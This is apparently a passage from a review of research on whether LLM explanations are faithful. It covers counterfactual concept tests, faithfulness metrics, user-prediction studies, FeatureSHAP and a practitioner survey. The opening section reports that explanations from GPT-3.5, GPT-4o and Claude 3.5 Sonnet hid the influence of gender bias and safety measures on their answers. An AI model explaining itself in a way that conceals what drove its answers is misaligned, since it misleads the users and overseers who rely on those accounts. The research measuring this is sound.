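*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model's explanations mention with what changes its answers. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different skills. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills and traits in more than 80% of trials and age in more than 60%, but never gender.

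For each concept in a question, such as age or gender, the method computes two numbers. The causal effect measures how much the model's distribution of answers shifts when only that concept changes:

effect = Σ p′(y) · ln( p′(y) / p(y) ), summed over the possible answers y

Here p is the probability of an answer to the original question and p′ its probability after the change. If there are several possible changes, the method averages over them. For the swap of genders, the effect is

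0.70 · ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 · ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42

The first number would be 0 if the answers had not shifted. The second number is how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered, which is 0 for gender. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across all concepts in the question. If the effects of age and skills were 0.05 and 0.20, and the explanations cited them 67% and 84% of the time, the correlation would be −0.82, because the explanations never mention gender, the most influential concept.

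A second LLM lists the concepts and writes the changed questions, and a statistical model pools the results of similar questions so that each question needs fewer samples. Matton and colleagues applied this method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since superseded. On questions designed to reveal social bias, some explanations hid the influence of bias, and explanations from all three models hid the influence of safety measures. On medical questions, the explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the models' answers.

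Changing the question tests the model's behaviour directly, so it gives stronger evidence than a disagreement with SHAP. The method holds every other concept constant, so it measures only direct effects. Its correlation also ignores the direction of an effect, so an explanation that cites age as an advantage gets full credit for mentioning age even if age counted against the applicant.

### Measures that cannot pick the right explanation

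Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested measures of faithfulness, including CC-SHAP. They made two altered versions of a model, mostly by supplying false facts in the prompt. One version might treat Rihanna as a researcher and the other as a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The researchers wrote an explanation to fit each version and checked whether a measure scored the fitting explanation higher than the other one. A measure's diagnosticity is the share of pairs it gets right, and random scores would give 0.50.

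| Measure | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

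The first figure in each cell is for Qwen 2.5 7B and the second for Gemma 2 9B. Paraphrasing means rewording the start of the model's written reasoning and checking whether the answer stays the same. It was the most reliable of the seven measures, but was significantly better than 0.50 in only five of eight tests.

Counterfactual edits, the word-insertion test described above, labels each explanation only as faithful or unfaithful, and a pair counts as a failure if both explanations get the same label. Its scores of zero therefore mean that it never distinguished the two explanations in a pair. This makes the test useless for comparing them, but does not mean that it rated the wrong explanation higher. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced such labels with graded scores for other measures, the results rose sharply, in one case from 0.008 to 0.824.

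CC-SHAP's extreme results on analogies are also hard to interpret, because the researchers' own check suggests that the attempts to alter facts often failed on that task. They almost always worked on the simple factual questions, where CC-SHAP scored between 0.54 and 0.60. That is slightly better than chance at telling a right explanation from a wrong one, so a high or low CC-SHAP value for a single answer is very weak evidence of whether its explanation is right. Most explanations in these tests were synthetic, and scores were generally lower for explanations that the model wrote itself.

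### More confidence, hardly more accuracy

In the original LIME experiments, people judged classifiers whose faults showed up in single words. LLMs behave in more complicated ways, and a natural test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict what the model will do next.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its self-explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 questions in each phase, a difference of two percentage points could easily be chance. The largest gain for any type of question was six percentage points, and accuracy fell by two on questions written by GPT-3.5.

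This result shows that people can feel they understand a model much better even when they can hardly predict it any better. Studies that collect only people's opinions would miss this. The participants saw no attribution scores, so the result is not direct evidence about highlighted words.

### FeatureSHAP and the opinions of 37 practitioners

Several studies of attributions for LLMs have relied on people's opinions of the explanations. In *CafGa* (2025), ten people used an interactive tool to group the words of a prompt before scoring them. In a second phase, participants rated the explanations with human-made groupings as the most helpful in 64% of comparisons. This supports letting users choose the groupings, but it does not show that doing so helped them understand the model better.

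Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues ran a larger survey of this kind in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2026). Their method, FeatureSHAP, explains why an LLM wrote a piece of code or a code summary. It splits the prompt into meaningful parts, such as separate requirements, runs the model on combinations of them, and computes Shapley values from the similarity of the outputs.

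The researchers first inserted irrelevant text into prompts, such as a sentence about zebras navigating caves by sonar, and kept only the cases where the output stayed exactly the same. FeatureSHAP gave the inserted text an average score of 0.010 to 0.049, compared with 0.041 to 0.102 for TokenSHAP and 0.161 to 0.194 for random scores. A low score is desirable here, but a score above zero is not necessarily a mistake. The inserted text did not change the output for the full prompt, but it may have changed the output when most of the real requirements were missing, and Shapley values include those cases.

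In a harder version of the test, the researchers inserted text from another prompt in the same dataset. They also asked GPT-5-mini to guess the scores from the prompt and the output, without running the model on any changed prompt. Its average scores for the irrelevant text were 0.014 to 0.031, about as low as FeatureSHAP's 0.009 to 0.035. FeatureSHAP scored the irrelevant text exactly zero more often, but a method can evidently do well on this test just by identifying text that looks out of place.

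For the survey, Vitale and colleagues recruited 37 people from their academic network, including 18 doctoral students and 7 people from industry. Each person rated six examples of highlighted prompts from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and usefulness. The median rating was 4 for both, although one example had a median of 3 for faithfulness.

Participants rated faithfulness by saying whether they agreed that the most highlighted parts mattered most to the output. They could not run the model on changed prompts, so their answers measured plausibility, meaning how well the highlighting matched their own expectations. The usefulness questions included whether the highlighting would help them accept, modify or reject the output, which required them to predict their own behaviour.

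A survey like this can show that developers understand the display, find the units sensible and would like to have the tool. But the researchers did not measure any decisions, so the survey cannot support their claim that FeatureSHAP helps practitioners "make more informed decisions". They could test this by giving developers generated code with known faults and comparing how many they find with FeatureSHAP's highlighting, with random highlighting and with none. The random highlighting is needed because any highlighting might make people read the prompt more carefully.

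### What researchers and practitioners report

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used explanation methods. The survey covered all kinds of models, and about 70% of respondents worked in academia.

| Response | Share of 34 |
|---|---|
| Used feature attribution | 70.6% |
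| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| Chose a method because rigorous research supported it | 29.4% |
| Checked explanations against expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Used a quantitative measure of correctness | 35.3% |
| Did not test faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% |
| Did not know how to check the quality of explanations | 44.1% |
| Found the methods at least moderately helpful | 76.5% |

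The 24 people who used feature attribution named 16 different techniques. More than three quarters of all respondents found explanations helpful, though almost half did not know how to check them. An unfaithful explanation can still help if it prompts someone to look at the data and find a real fault. But Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, and they cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

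They also had an LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences. It classified 77% as proposing a new method, 56% as claiming to test faithfulness and 11% as including a user study. The researchers checked 25 of its judgements by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap between new methods and user studies is far too large to be due to misclassification.

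They conclude that the field should put less effort into new methods and more into deciding what explanations are for. A paper should define its goal precisely enough for an experiment to prove it wrong, then test the explanation with the people and the task it is meant for. They give LIME's neighbourhood as one example of what is missing, because nobody has specified which aspect of the explanation it is supposed to control.

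The paper discusses three objections. One is that existing methods may be so flawed that building theory around them would waste time, and that researchers should drop them and try new ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that they want clear goals and tests for future methods, which does not require proving theorems about old ones. Another objection is that quick empirical work helps practitioners now, while theoretical foundations may take years. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that quick work has benefits but expect a sound theory to bring larger and more lasting ones.

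The last objection is that theory often follows practice, as it did in deep learning, where engineers found successful designs long before anyone could explain them. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions measurably improved, and that explainability has none. This is a good reply for methods whose stated purpose is to increase trust or understanding, but it is less convincing for narrow uses such as finding injected text with ContextCite, where a researcher can measure success directly.
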